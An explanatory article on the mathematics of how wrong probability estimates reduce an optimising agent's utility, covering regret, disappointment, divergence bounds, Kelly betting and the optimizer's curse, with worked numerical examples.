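# How errors in an agent's beliefs reduce the utility it obtains when it optimises

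## What does it mean for a wrong belief to cost an agent utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. For each possible action, an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) scores each possible result by how good it would be, weights the score by the probability of that result, and adds up the weighted scores. It then takes the action with the highest total. In practice, the probabilities are usually estimates, which are wrong to some degree. An agent can therefore follow the rule correctly and still pick a worse action than it would have picked with better probabilities. Decision analysts, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all studied the resulting loss, but they often use different names for it and sometimes use the same name for different things.

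In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella. There are two actions, taking it and leaving it, and two states of the world, rain and no rain, over which the walker has no control. An action and a state together fix an outcome. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it: 10 for walking dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet. If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it has 5 whatever the weather. The walker should take it. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is

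$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, V(o),$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and V is the true utility, meaning the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise.

The units of utility are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. The relative spacing between outcomes does matter. If the same three outcomes, in the same order, had utilities of 8, 4 and 2, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4. So a loss of 0.1 units is large or small only in comparison with the other stakes in the same decision.

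Dividing the original scores by ten simplifies the umbrella problem. The agent can take a sure 0.5 (the umbrella) or a bet that yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise (leaving the umbrella and hoping for dry weather). The sure option is better by 0.1 in expectation. What happens if the agent believes the chance of winning is something other than 0.4?

### Promised, obtained and attainable value

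Two probability distributions are now in play. The estimated distribution, Q, is the one the agent actually uses to compute expected utilities. The ideal distribution, P, is the yardstick for measuring the loss. For the bet, P gives a 0.4 chance of winning. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under Q; call that action â. Three values then describe the decision:

- the promised value, E_Q[V | â], which is what the agent's own estimate gives for the action it chose;
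- the obtained value, E_P[V | â], which is what that same action is worth under the ideal distribution;
- the attainable value, max_a E_P[V | a], which is what the best available action is worth under the ideal distribution.

Disappointment is the promised value minus the obtained value. Regret is the attainable value minus the obtained value.

The obtained value is an average, so it leaves out luck. The bet pays either 1 or 0, and 0.4 is its average payoff. An agent that takes the sure 0.5 has no regret in this sense, even if the bet would have paid 1, because 0.5 was the most that anyone with the ideal distribution could have expected. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler treat luck in much the same way in a 2006 article, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in part in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. They model the realised payoff as a random draw around the action's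 true value. They call the gap between payoff and estimate the "postdecision surprise", and its average over many decisions tends towards the average gap between true value and estimate.

Now give the agent some wrong estimates of the 0.4 chance.

| Estimated chance of winning | Choice | Promised | Obtained | Attainable | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | sure thing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
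| 0.6 | bet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | bet | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A wrong belief reduces the utility an agent obtains only when it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can take a sure utility of 0.5 or a bet that yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. If it estimates that probability at 0.45, it still takes the sure 0.5, as it would with the right probability, and loses nothing. If it estimates 0.6, it takes the bet and gets 0.4 on average, which is 0.1 less than the sure option. This shortfall is its regret. If it estimates 0.9, its disappointment, the gap between the utility it expects and the average it gets, grows from 0.2 to 0.5, but its regret stays at 0.1 because it makes the same choice.

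*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) gives the example of a couple who must book either an outdoor or an indoor wedding venue months ahead. At some critical probability of rain, the two venues are equally good. If the couple's guess and the true probability are on the same side of that critical value, they book the right venue and lose no utility, however large their error. But when an agent chooses a quantity, such as how much to stake on a bet, almost any error changes its choice a little, and so it usually loses a little utility.

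An agent can also have disappointment without regret, or regret without disappointment. If the true chance of winning is instead 0.7, the bet is the better option. An agent that estimates 0.9 correctly takes the bet, and has a disappointment of 0.2 and no regret. An agent that estimates 0.3 takes the sure thing and receives the 0.5 it expected, so its disappointment is zero, but its regret is 0.2. I think the second case is more worrying in practice, if only because the agent's own records show that every action it took was worth what it expected, and so contain no sign of trouble. Detecting regret requires knowing something about the actions the agent did not take. Regret is also never negative, while disappointment can be, as when an agent estimates 0.55, takes the bet, and does better than it expected.

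Authors differ in their terminology. Ben-Haim uses "regret" and "disappointment" interchangeably for the promised value minus the obtained value. In *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski defines regret as the welfare an action loses relative to the best action in the true state of nature, where a "state" may itself be a probability distribution. Aldous and Bruss call this loss the cost of an error.

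### What makes a distribution ideal

In a simulation, the ideal distribution is the one the programmer wrote down. The computer draws the outcomes from it, so anyone can work out the loss from using a different one, either by algebra or by running the program enough times. A fair die is close to this situation, but most decisions are not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three ways to read the probabilities in an expected utility: as the agent's own degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The agent's own beliefs are no use for measuring regret, because any agent that maximises expected utility has zero regret when judged by them, however foolish they are. Regret can be measured against the chances or the evidence, and it can differ between the two for the same decision. Suppose the chance of winning the bet is 0.4 but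 all the agent's evidence supports 0.6. Taking the bet then has a regret of 0.1 measured against the chance, but zero measured against the evidence, because the agent did the best it could with the evidence it had.

The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, takes the evidential reading. The project centred on the gap between an ideal and an estimated distribution. An agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and revises it by Bayes' rule into a posterior as evidence arrives. The ideal distribution is the posterior that results from a well-specified prior and everything the agent knows, explicitly or implicitly. In the simplest case the world samples from this distribution, as with a die whose probabilities the agent knows. Outside such cases, the team wrote that it was still philosophically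 confused about what characterises the ideal distribution and whether each situation has only one. The doubt about uniqueness affects the definition of regret, because if two distributions have an equal claim to be ideal, the same decision has two values of regret, and the mathematics gives no way to choose between them.

Decision analysts had a version of this argument decades earlier. Smith and Winkler describe the true value of an option as the expected utility an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. An actual study might be a $50,000 consulting job, while finding the true value could cost millions. In a footnote, they report that Tani objected to the word "true" in 1978 because such a value is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows, and that he preferred "authentic". Smith and Winkler kept "true" as the natural and standard term, which seems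 reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that the value exists independently of anyone's information.

The worry is strongest for one-off events. Aldous and Bruss start from the view that a question such as whether a certain politician will win re-election either has no true probability or has one that nobody can ever know, so no one can show that a guess of 60% is better than a guess of 40%. They don't dispute this for a single question, but using many questions gets partly around the problem. In a prediction tournament, each forecaster states a probability for every event and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The expected penalty has two parts. One depends only on the true probabilities and is the same for everyone. The other is the squared distance between the forecaster's probabilities and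 the true ones. Subtracting one forecaster's total from another's cancels the common part, so over enough questions the difference shows who was closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody knows them. It is much harder to work out how far off each forecaster was in absolute terms, which Aldous and Bruss call a deep question. The argument also assumes that true probabilities exist, so it won't persuade someone who denies that.

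### Where the errors come from

An estimated distribution can differ from the ideal one for three different reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Random estimation error comes from having too little data. Suppose the agent watches ten independent plays of the bet, uses the winning fraction as its estimate, and acts as if that estimate were accurate, which Manski calls "as-if optimization". With a true chance of 0.4, six or more of the ten plays will be wins in about 17% of samples, and in those samples the agent wrongly takes the bet. Its regret, averaged over samples, is that 17% times the 0.1 it loses each time, or a little under 0.02. More data reduces this kind of error, and after a hundred plays the chance of the same mistake is below 2%.

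More data does not correct misspecification, which occurs when the agent's set of hypotheses, or its prior, fails to represent the process that produces the outcomes. Suppose the agent is certain that the chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.8. As the plays accumulate, it will settle on 0.6, the value nearer the true chance, and keep taking the bet, losing 0.1 on average each time. Manski distinguishes the state space, which contains every state the decision maker considers possible, from the model space, which contains the states that the working model allows. Econometricians often defend as-if optimisation with theorems showing that an estimate converges on the truth as the sample grows, but those theorems apply only when the truth lies inside the model space. Manski proposes judging a decision rule by how it performs across the whole state space, which is sound advice but helps only with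 possibilities that someone has thought to include.

An agent may be unable to avoid misspecification entirely. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) discusses realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Strong guarantees for Bayesian learning often depend on it. Without it, an agent's beliefs may never settle and can swing back and forth as evidence comes in. Demski considers the assumption unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution such an agent could explicitly use.

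The remaining source of error is limited computation. An agent may have all the evidence it needs and a good prior, and still fail to work out what follows. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone offering £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people accept, so by the rules of probability they should be confident of it, but they aren't. Storage is also a problem. A robot with beliefs about just 50 independent yes-or-no propositions needs a probability for each of their 2^50 combinations, which is more than a thousand trillion.

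Agents use shortcuts to keep computation manageable, and these can reintroduce misspecification. A robot could cut its 2^50 probabilities down to 50 by treating all the propositions as probabilistically independent. But warm weather makes both an open window and people on the street more likely, so an open window is evidence of people outside, and a robot that assumes independence will miss that evidence. The *AISC team report* gives the same two obstacles as its reasons for thinking the ideal distribution is out of reach in practice: priors are hard to specify, and updating is hard to compute.

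An agent can be wrong about what outcomes are worth as well as about what will happen, and the same definitions apply if its distribution also covers possible values of V. Often the agent sees only a proxy utility, U, which equals V plus an error. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as using test scores in place of education and step counts in place of health. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which is that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

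## How much does a wrong probability cost in a single decision?

An agent can bound its regret if it knows roughly how large its errors are, even if it doesn't know whether they are too high or too low. If the expected utility it calculates for every available action is within *e* of the expected utility under the ideal distribution, its regret is at most 2*e*.

### A ceiling for any decision

Write f(a) for the value of an action under the ideal distribution and g(a) for the agent's estimate of that value. Let a\* be the action with the highest f, and let â be the action with the highest g, which is the one the agent takes. Adding and subtracting the estimates splits the regret into three parts:

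$$f(a^*) - f(\hat a) = [f(a^*) - g(a^*)] + [g(a^*) - g(\hat a)] + [g(\hat a) - f(\hat a)].$$

The agent underrates the best action by f(a\*) − g(a\*), which is at most *e*. The difference g(a\*) − g(â) is zero or negative, because â has the highest estimate. The remaining term, g(â) − f(â), is the agent's disappointment with the action it took, and is also at most *e*. So the total can't exceed 2*e*.

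Only two of the agent's errors matter in this proof, underrating the best action and overrating the chosen one. Its other errors, however large, don't reduce the utility it obtains unless they change its choice. If an imperfect search leads it to choose an action whose estimate is *d* below the highest, the upper bound on the loss rises by *d*. The same proof works for whole plans, though *e* then usually grows with the length of the plan.

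The total variation distance between P and Q limits how large *e* can be. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. For a given action, the expected utilities under P and Q differ by the sum of (P(o | a) − Q(o | a)) V(o) over all outcomes. This sum is largest when V is 1 for every outcome that is more probable under P and 0 for all the others. It then equals the difference between that set's probability under P and its probability under Q, which is the total variation distance. So *e* is at most this distance, and regret is at most twice it. If the distance varies between actions, the bounds use the largest one. If utilities span a range R instead of 1, both bounds are multiplied by R.

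Papers use different units for divergence, so their results may not be directly comparable. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses a "variational divergence" that already includes the factor of two, so in those units the upper bound on regret is the divergence itself.

Regret can reach the ceiling of twice the total variation distance when an agent chooses between two bets on a biased coin. One bet pays 1 on heads and the other pays 1 on tails. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent believes it is 0.5, so the distance is 0.1. The agent values both bets at 0.5 and may well take tails. Tails is worth 0.4 and heads 0.6, so the regret is 0.2, which equals the ceiling. Regret can also come close to the ceiling without a tie. An agent that believes the chance of heads is 0.499 strictly prefers tails and still loses 0.2, against a ceiling of 0.202.

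The factor of two appears because one wrong probability makes the agent both underrate heads and overrate tails. In the umbrella problem, the agent knows the exact value of the sure option, so it can misjudge only the bet, and its regret is at most *e*.

In most decisions, regret is far below the upper bound of twice the total variation distance. When the agent in the umbrella bet put a 0.4 chance at 0.9, its regret was 0.1, but the bound was 1. A tighter bound has to take account of the available actions.

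### The exact loss when there are two states

*On the Cost of Misperception* (Gossner and Steiner, 2018) derives the exact loss for a world with two states, 0 and 1, whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. The true probability of state 1 is p, and the agent acts as if it were q.

Plotted against p, each action's expected utility is a straight line from its utility in state 0 to its utility in state 1. A correctly informed agent always takes the action whose line is highest at p, so its payoff v(p) follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as p rises. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) shows that every action that is best at some belief is best over a single interval of beliefs.

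Now suppose the agent believes q. It picks the line that is highest at q, which is the tangent to v at that point. But the truth is p, so what the agent obtains is the height of that tangent at p. Its regret is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent:

$$L(p,q) = v(p) - \big[v(q) + v'(q)(p - q)\big].$$

Integration by parts turns this into Gossner and Steiner's lemma:

$$L(p,q) = \int_p^q v''(s)\,(s-p)\,ds.$$

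The second derivative v'' measures how sharply the curve v bends. In their model, the agent forms its belief before it meets a decision problem, which is drawn at random from those in its environment. The curve v is the agent's average payoff over all these problems, and the averaging makes v smooth enough to have a second derivative.

In a single problem with a few actions, v is piecewise linear and its slope changes only at corners where two actions tie. The integral then becomes a sum over the corners between p and q, and each term is the corner's distance from p multiplied by the change in slope there.

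A farmer can plant a crop that pays 1 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, plant another that pays 1 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, or rent out the field for a sure 0.7. The dry-year crop is best when the chance of a wet year is below 0.3, renting is best between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wet-year crop is best above 0.7. The slope of the best expected payoff, plotted against the chance of a wet year, changes by 1 at each of these two ties, so each tie between the believed and true chances adds a loss equal to its distance from the true chance. If the true chance is 0.2, a farmer who believes it is 0.5 rents out the field and loses 0.1. A farmer who believes it is 0.8 crosses both ties, plants the wet-year crop and loses 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is the difference between the dry-year crop's expected payoff of 0.8 and the wet-year crop's 0.2.

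Across many decision problems, v''(s) combines how often two leading actions tie at s with how much their payoffs diverge on either side of the tie. The loss depends on the agent's environment only through v'', so two environments with different actions and payoffs give the same loss for every error if they have the same v''.

The same curvature determines the value of information. Gossner and Steiner show that a weak signal, which moves the agent's belief only slightly away from p, raises expected utility by roughly v''(p)/2 times the variance of the new belief. A small error lowers expected utility by roughly v''(p)/2 times its square, so where small errors do little harm, learning slightly more also helps little. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) likewise shows that, with any number of states, information has positive value only if it might move the agent to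 a belief at which its current action is no longer optimal.

### Scoring a forecast and scoring a decision

L is the gap between the convex curve v and its tangent, which is called the Bregman divergence of v. L(p,q) and L(q,p) can differ, so L isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, extends this to any number of outcomes. The curve becomes a surface, but only its shape along the straight line between the two distributions affects the loss, so the two-state drawing is still accurate. He also proves that the regret is a true Bregman divergence only if the surface has no corners. At a corner, the agent is indifferent between actions whose true values may differ, so its belief alone doesn't determine its loss. In that case, Harremoës uses the loss from the best of the tied actions.

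Bregman divergences also appear in the scoring of forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster once the outcome is known, and stating an honest probability maximises the expected reward. One example is the negative of the squared penalty used in prediction tournaments. Choosing what probability to state is a decision, so a proper rule has a value function G, the expected reward of a forecaster who states the true probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that a rule is proper exactly when the expected reward for stating q, if the true probability is p, equals the height at p of the tangent to G at q. The forecaster's expected shortfall is therefore L, with G in place of v.

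Conversely, Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions, is a weighted collection of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who doesn't yet know whether the decision will be about investing or treating a patient. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, the weight on each threshold equals the curvature at that point. This gives the same integral for regret that Gossner and Steiner derived from economics nine years later.

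Picking a scoring rule amounts to guessing which decisions people will use the forecasts for. This explains why, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports, different proper rules quite often rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, one forecaster says 0.4 and another says 0.8. The forecast of 0.4 is closer, but it leads to the wrong choice when the decision threshold is 0.45, while 0.8 leads to the right one.

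With two states, an agent whose belief lies between the truth and another agent's belief does at least as well as that other agent in every decision, because moving q further from p in the same direction can only add ties to the sum. *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) uses this to rank biases in how people update on evidence. If one agent's reading of each possible signal lies between the correct reading and another agent's, the first agent does at least as well in any decision it makes after one signal.

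Which of two biased agents does better can change as they see more signals. Suppose one agent gives bad news its full weight and good news slightly too little, while another gives both only half the weight it should. After one signal, the first agent is better informed. Frick and colleagues show that after enough signals, the second does better in every decision, because its errors on good and bad news cancel. Small errors in reading each signal therefore don't always produce a small error in the final belief.

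### One threshold, or many

In a single yes-or-no choice, all of the curvature is at the threshold where the two options tie. The integral therefore gives the same pattern as the umbrella bet. The agent loses nothing while its estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability p, and once the estimate crosses the threshold it loses a fixed amount, equal to the distance from p to the threshold times the change in slope.

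Suppose instead that the agent faces many such choices and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then v'' is constant. If its value is k, the integral gives

$$L(p,q) = \frac{k}{2}\,(q-p)^2,$$

so doubling the error quadruples the loss. With k = 1, an error of 0.1 costs 0.005 on average. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand. One threshold in ten falls between the belief and the truth, and in those cases the average loss is 0.05.

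Curvature is also constant in some choices of quantity. Suppose an agent buys x contracts, each of which costs r and pays 1 if some event happens, and the risk or trouble of holding them lowers its payoff by x²/(2κ). The agent maximises x(p − r) − x²/(2κ) by buying κ(p − r) contracts. Its best payoff is κ(p − r)²/2, so v'' equals κ at every p.

In a 2023 article in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, Aldous and Bruss study gamblers who follow this rule, buying in proportion to the gap between the probability they perceive and the price. They adopt the rule as the simplest way to bet more when the gap is larger, and squared errors still appear even though they don't derive the rule from a cost of holding contracts.

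In their simplest model, two people disagree about an event and trade at the midpoint of their probabilities. If you say 20% and a friend says 30%, the price is 25 cents for a contract that pays $1. You sell and the friend buys. With κ = 100, five contracts change hands. If the true probability is 22%, you gain 3 cents on each contract on average, or 15 cents in all. In general, your average gain is

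$$\frac{\kappa}{4}\Big[(\text{friend's error})^2 - (\text{your error})^2\Big].$$

Here the errors are 8 points and 2 points, and 25 × (0.0064 − 0.0004) is again 15 cents. Aldous and Bruss state the result for gamblers whose errors average zero, so that the squares become variances, but the identity holds for any pair of errors. It measures something slightly different from regret, because here one person profits from the other's mistake.

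### Betting with logarithmic utility

A gambler who reinvests a fortune over many bets has reason to maximise its expected logarithm, since this is what governs long-run growth. John Kelly connected this kind of gambling with information theory in 1956. Take a bet at even odds, which the gambler wins with probability p. Staking a fraction x of the fortune multiplies it by 1 + x after a win and by 1 − x after a loss, so the expected growth is

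$$p \ln(1+x) + (1-p)\ln(1-x).$$

The best stake is x = 2p − 1. A gambler who believes q stakes 2q − 1 instead, and its growth is ln 2 + p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting this from the best possible growth leaves

$$L(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, information theory's standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The corresponding curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)). *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) gives the same expression, summed over any number of outcomes, as the regret of a forecaster rewarded with the logarithm of the probability they stated for the outcome that occurred.

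If the true chance of winning is 0.6, the best stake is a fifth of the fortune. The growth rates below are in nats (natural-log units), so a rate of 0.01 means the fortune grows by about 1% per bet.

| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Growth per bet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | nothing | 0 | 0.0201 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.0201 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 30% | 0.0147 | 0.0054 |
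| 0.70 | 40% | −0.0024 | 0.0226 |
| 0.90 | 80% | −0.2911 | 0.3112 |
| 1.00 | everything | ruin | infinite |

A gambler who believes the chance of winning is 0.7 when it is really 0.6 has an advantage on every bet but still tends to lose money over time. Over a hundred bets, growth at the best rate multiplies a fortune by about 7.5, while this gambler's rate shrinks it by about a fifth. Someone who wrongly believed there was no advantage, and so didn't bet, would have done better. The gambler's expected wealth still rises by 8% per bet, because rare runs of luck bring very large gains. An agent that cared only about expected money would stake everything whether it believed the chance was 0.6 or 0.7, so the same wrong belief would cost it nothing.

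When the chance of winning is close to one half, Aldous and Bruss approximate the growth rate as 2(δ² − ξ²), where δ is the real advantage over one half and ξ is the error in estimating it. On this approximation, the gambler breaks even when the error equals the advantage. They also average the growth rate over random errors, assuming the gambler doesn't bet when the bet looks unfavourable. If the real advantage is 0.1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, their formula gives average growth of about 0.0048, roughly a quarter of the 0.02 that a gambler who knew the real chance would get.

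The same absolute error can cause a far larger loss when the true probability is away from one half. Estimating a true chance of 0.01 as 0.001 loses about 0.014 nats, while an error of the same size at 0.5 loses about 0.00016. The loss also depends on the direction of the error, since overestimating the 0.01 chance by the same amount, as 0.019, loses about 0.0026 nats.

With ordinary assets, some errors in an investor's probabilities do no harm, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not measure the loss from error for investors in general. Harremoës proves that if every error lowers a log-growth investor's growth rate, the loss must equal this divergence, and each available asset must pay out in only one outcome. In his example of ordinary assets, one asset doubles whenever another halves, and vice versa. The best portfolio holds only the first asset as long as the chance that the second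 doubles is at most 20%, so an investor who puts that chance at 5% when it is really 15% loses no growth.

### Dividing a budget

The same divergence measures the utility an agent loses when it divides a fixed budget using wrong values. Suppose an agent shops for a household that gets diminishing returns from each good. The household's utility is the sum of the logarithms of the quantities, each multiplied by a weight for how much that good matters, and the weights add up to 1. The agent does best by spending in proportion to the weights, so a good with a weight of 0.3 gets 30% of the budget. If it uses estimated weights instead, the utility it loses is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated weights. The divergence applies even though only the values are uncertain, because the weights are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do.

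Suppose the true weights on three goods are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent thinks they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The agent loses about 0.052 in utility, the same as if its budget were cut by 5% and it divided the rest according to the true weights. If its estimates are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the loss is equivalent to a cut of about 35%. The loss grows without limit as the estimated weight on the third good goes to zero.

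The opposite mistake does less harm. An agent that spends a tenth of its budget on something worthless, and divides the rest correctly, loses only as much utility as it would from a 10% budget cut. The two losses differ so much because utility here is logarithmic, which makes having none of a valued good infinitely bad. If the utility function let the household do without the good, forgetting it would cause a finite loss.

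### Which errors cost the most

When an agent chooses a quantity and its payoff varies smoothly, small errors in its probabilities usually reduce the payoff only slightly. Aldous and Bruss explain this with elementary calculus. A small error in the probability shifts the chosen quantity by a proportional amount, and because the payoff is flat at its peak, the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that shift. A single yes-or-no choice has no flat peak, but the average loss over many such choices is also roughly proportional to the square of the error, because halving the error halves both the chance that it changes the choice and the typical loss when it does.

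In both situations the loss is roughly v''(p)(q − p)²/2, which for small errors is far below the general ceiling. With evenly spread thresholds and k = 1, an agent whose probability is off by 0.05 loses 0.00125 on average, compared with a ceiling of 0.1 (twice the total variation distance). That average is taken over many decisions, and an agent making one important choice near its threshold can lose more.

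Squared error is a poor guide when stakes are very large and probabilities very small, a case Aldous and Bruss explicitly exclude from their analysis. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 whose true probability is 0.002. An agent that puts the probability at 0.0005 expects to lose only 0.5 without the precaution, so it skips the precaution. The true expected loss is 2, so an error of 0.0015 in the probability produces a regret of 1.

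They also exclude systems with a critical value, such as epidemics. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases shrinks to about 77 after 50 generations if each case causes an average of 0.95 new infections, but grows to about 11,500 if the average is 1.05. The 2*e* ceiling still holds, but a small error in the infection rate can produce a large *e*.

A duel in the same article is another exception. Two people with one shot each walk towards each other, and each must decide when to fire. An error about the opponent's skill changes the chance of winning in proportion to the error, not its square. Aldous and Bruss attribute this to the way they set up the model, but the payoff also has a corner. Firing early steadily lowers the chance of a hit, and waiting too long lets the opponent fire first, so there is no flat peak where a small mistake would make little difference.

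Errors of equal size can also reduce utility by different amounts depending on their direction. By Gossner and Steiner's lemma, an error loses more utility if it moves the agent's belief towards probabilities at which ties are common. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between lotteries that pay different random amounts in each of two states. The lotteries' expected values tend to be closest when the states are equally likely, so ties are most common near one half. If the true probability is 0.3, their formula implies that an estimate of 0.5 loses about two-thirds more utility than an estimate of 0.1. The pattern can reverse when the alternative to a lottery is a fixed and unusually attractive payment. Such a payment ties with the lottery most often when the lottery's value is most variable, which happens when the probability is near 0 or 1, so errors away from one half lose more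 utility.

Suppose an agent can't avoid random errors in recalling a probability, and takes whatever it recalls at face value. Gossner and Steiner show that it does better on average if it memorises a slightly wrong number, shifted away from the direction in which errors lose more utility. In the choice between lotteries, an agent that learns the probability is 0.3 should memorise a slightly lower number.

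## Why does the best-looking option disappoint?

Suppose a firm has unbiased estimates of what ten projects are worth, meaning that if it repeated the study of any one project many times, the errors would average zero. The firm picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, that project is still worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to come top when its value has been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name, though Harrison and March had described it in a 1984 article on "postdecision surprises". The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. The highest bidder for an oil field, for example, has probably overestimated the oil in it.

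### Why unbiased estimates don't prevent it

A variant of the proof behind the 2*e* ceiling shows why unbiased estimates still disappoint. Again, f is an option's true value, g is its estimate, a\* is the best option and â is the one the agent takes. The disappointment splits into three parts:

$$g(\hat a) - f(\hat a) = [g(\hat a) - g(a^*)] + [g(a^*) - f(a^*)] + [f(a^*) - f(\hat a)].$$

The difference g(â) − g(a\*) is zero or positive, because â has the highest estimate. The difference g(a\*) − f(a\*) is the estimation error on the best option, and it averages zero because a\* depends only on the true values and not on anyone's estimates. What remains, f(a\*) − f(â), is the agent's regret, which is never negative. Averaging over the possible estimates gives

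$$E[\text{disappointment}] = E[g(\hat a) - g(a^*)] + E[\text{regret}] \ge 0.$$

Ben-Haim proves the inequality from the same facts. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, even if the errors on different options are correlated. Expected disappointment is zero only if no other option ever gets a higher estimate than the one that is actually best.

The equation also implies that if an agent's estimates are unbiased and its choices disappoint it by 0.1 on average, its average regret is at most 0.1. An agent that always estimates a 0.7 chance as 0.3 can have more regret than disappointment, but only because its estimates are biased.

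### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, and its mean is 0.85. Since the option the agent chooses is worth 0, the agent's expected disappointment is also 0.85.

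| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The figures for up to ten options are from Smith and Winkler, and the one for fifteen is from *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022). The last figure is from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, as quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Each extra option adds less disappointment than the one before, and even a thousand options raise it only to about 3.2. The growth is slow because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution, and it can be much faster when the errors are heavy-tailed.

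The regret in all of these cases is zero. Every option is worth the same, so the agent could not have chosen better, however far the result falls short of its estimate. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) also argues that the optimiser may be deciding well and that the mistake is in the value it expects to get.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes two measures of the overestimate used by researchers who study randomised experiments. The first, disappointment, is the highest estimate minus the true value of the treatment with that estimate, which is the one chosen. The second is the highest estimate minus the true value of the best treatment. The first minus the second is the regret, which equals the best treatment's true value minus the chosen one's. An experimenter who cares only about regret needs to find the best treatment but does not need an accurate estimate of its effect.

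An inflated estimate does cause regret if the agent compares it with something whose value it knows. Suppose the firm has three projects worth 0 each, with the same unit errors, and can also earn a sure 0.5 from a bank. The highest of the three estimates is above 0.5 about 67% of the time. The firm then invests and gets 0 instead of 0.5, so its average regret is 0.33. With one project, it would make this mistake 31% of the time. With thirty, it would almost always make it, even though each estimate is just as accurate.

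### Options that differ in value

The best option is easier to pick out when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit errors. The disappointment figures they published in 2006 were wrong because of an error in the simulation, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The regret figures below come from numerical integration using the same set-up, not from the correction.

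| Separation Δ | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. At a separation of 1 it is still 0.54, about two and a half times the original figure. Claims that disappointment is negligible once options differ by a couple of standard deviations are probably based on the old numbers, which Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce.

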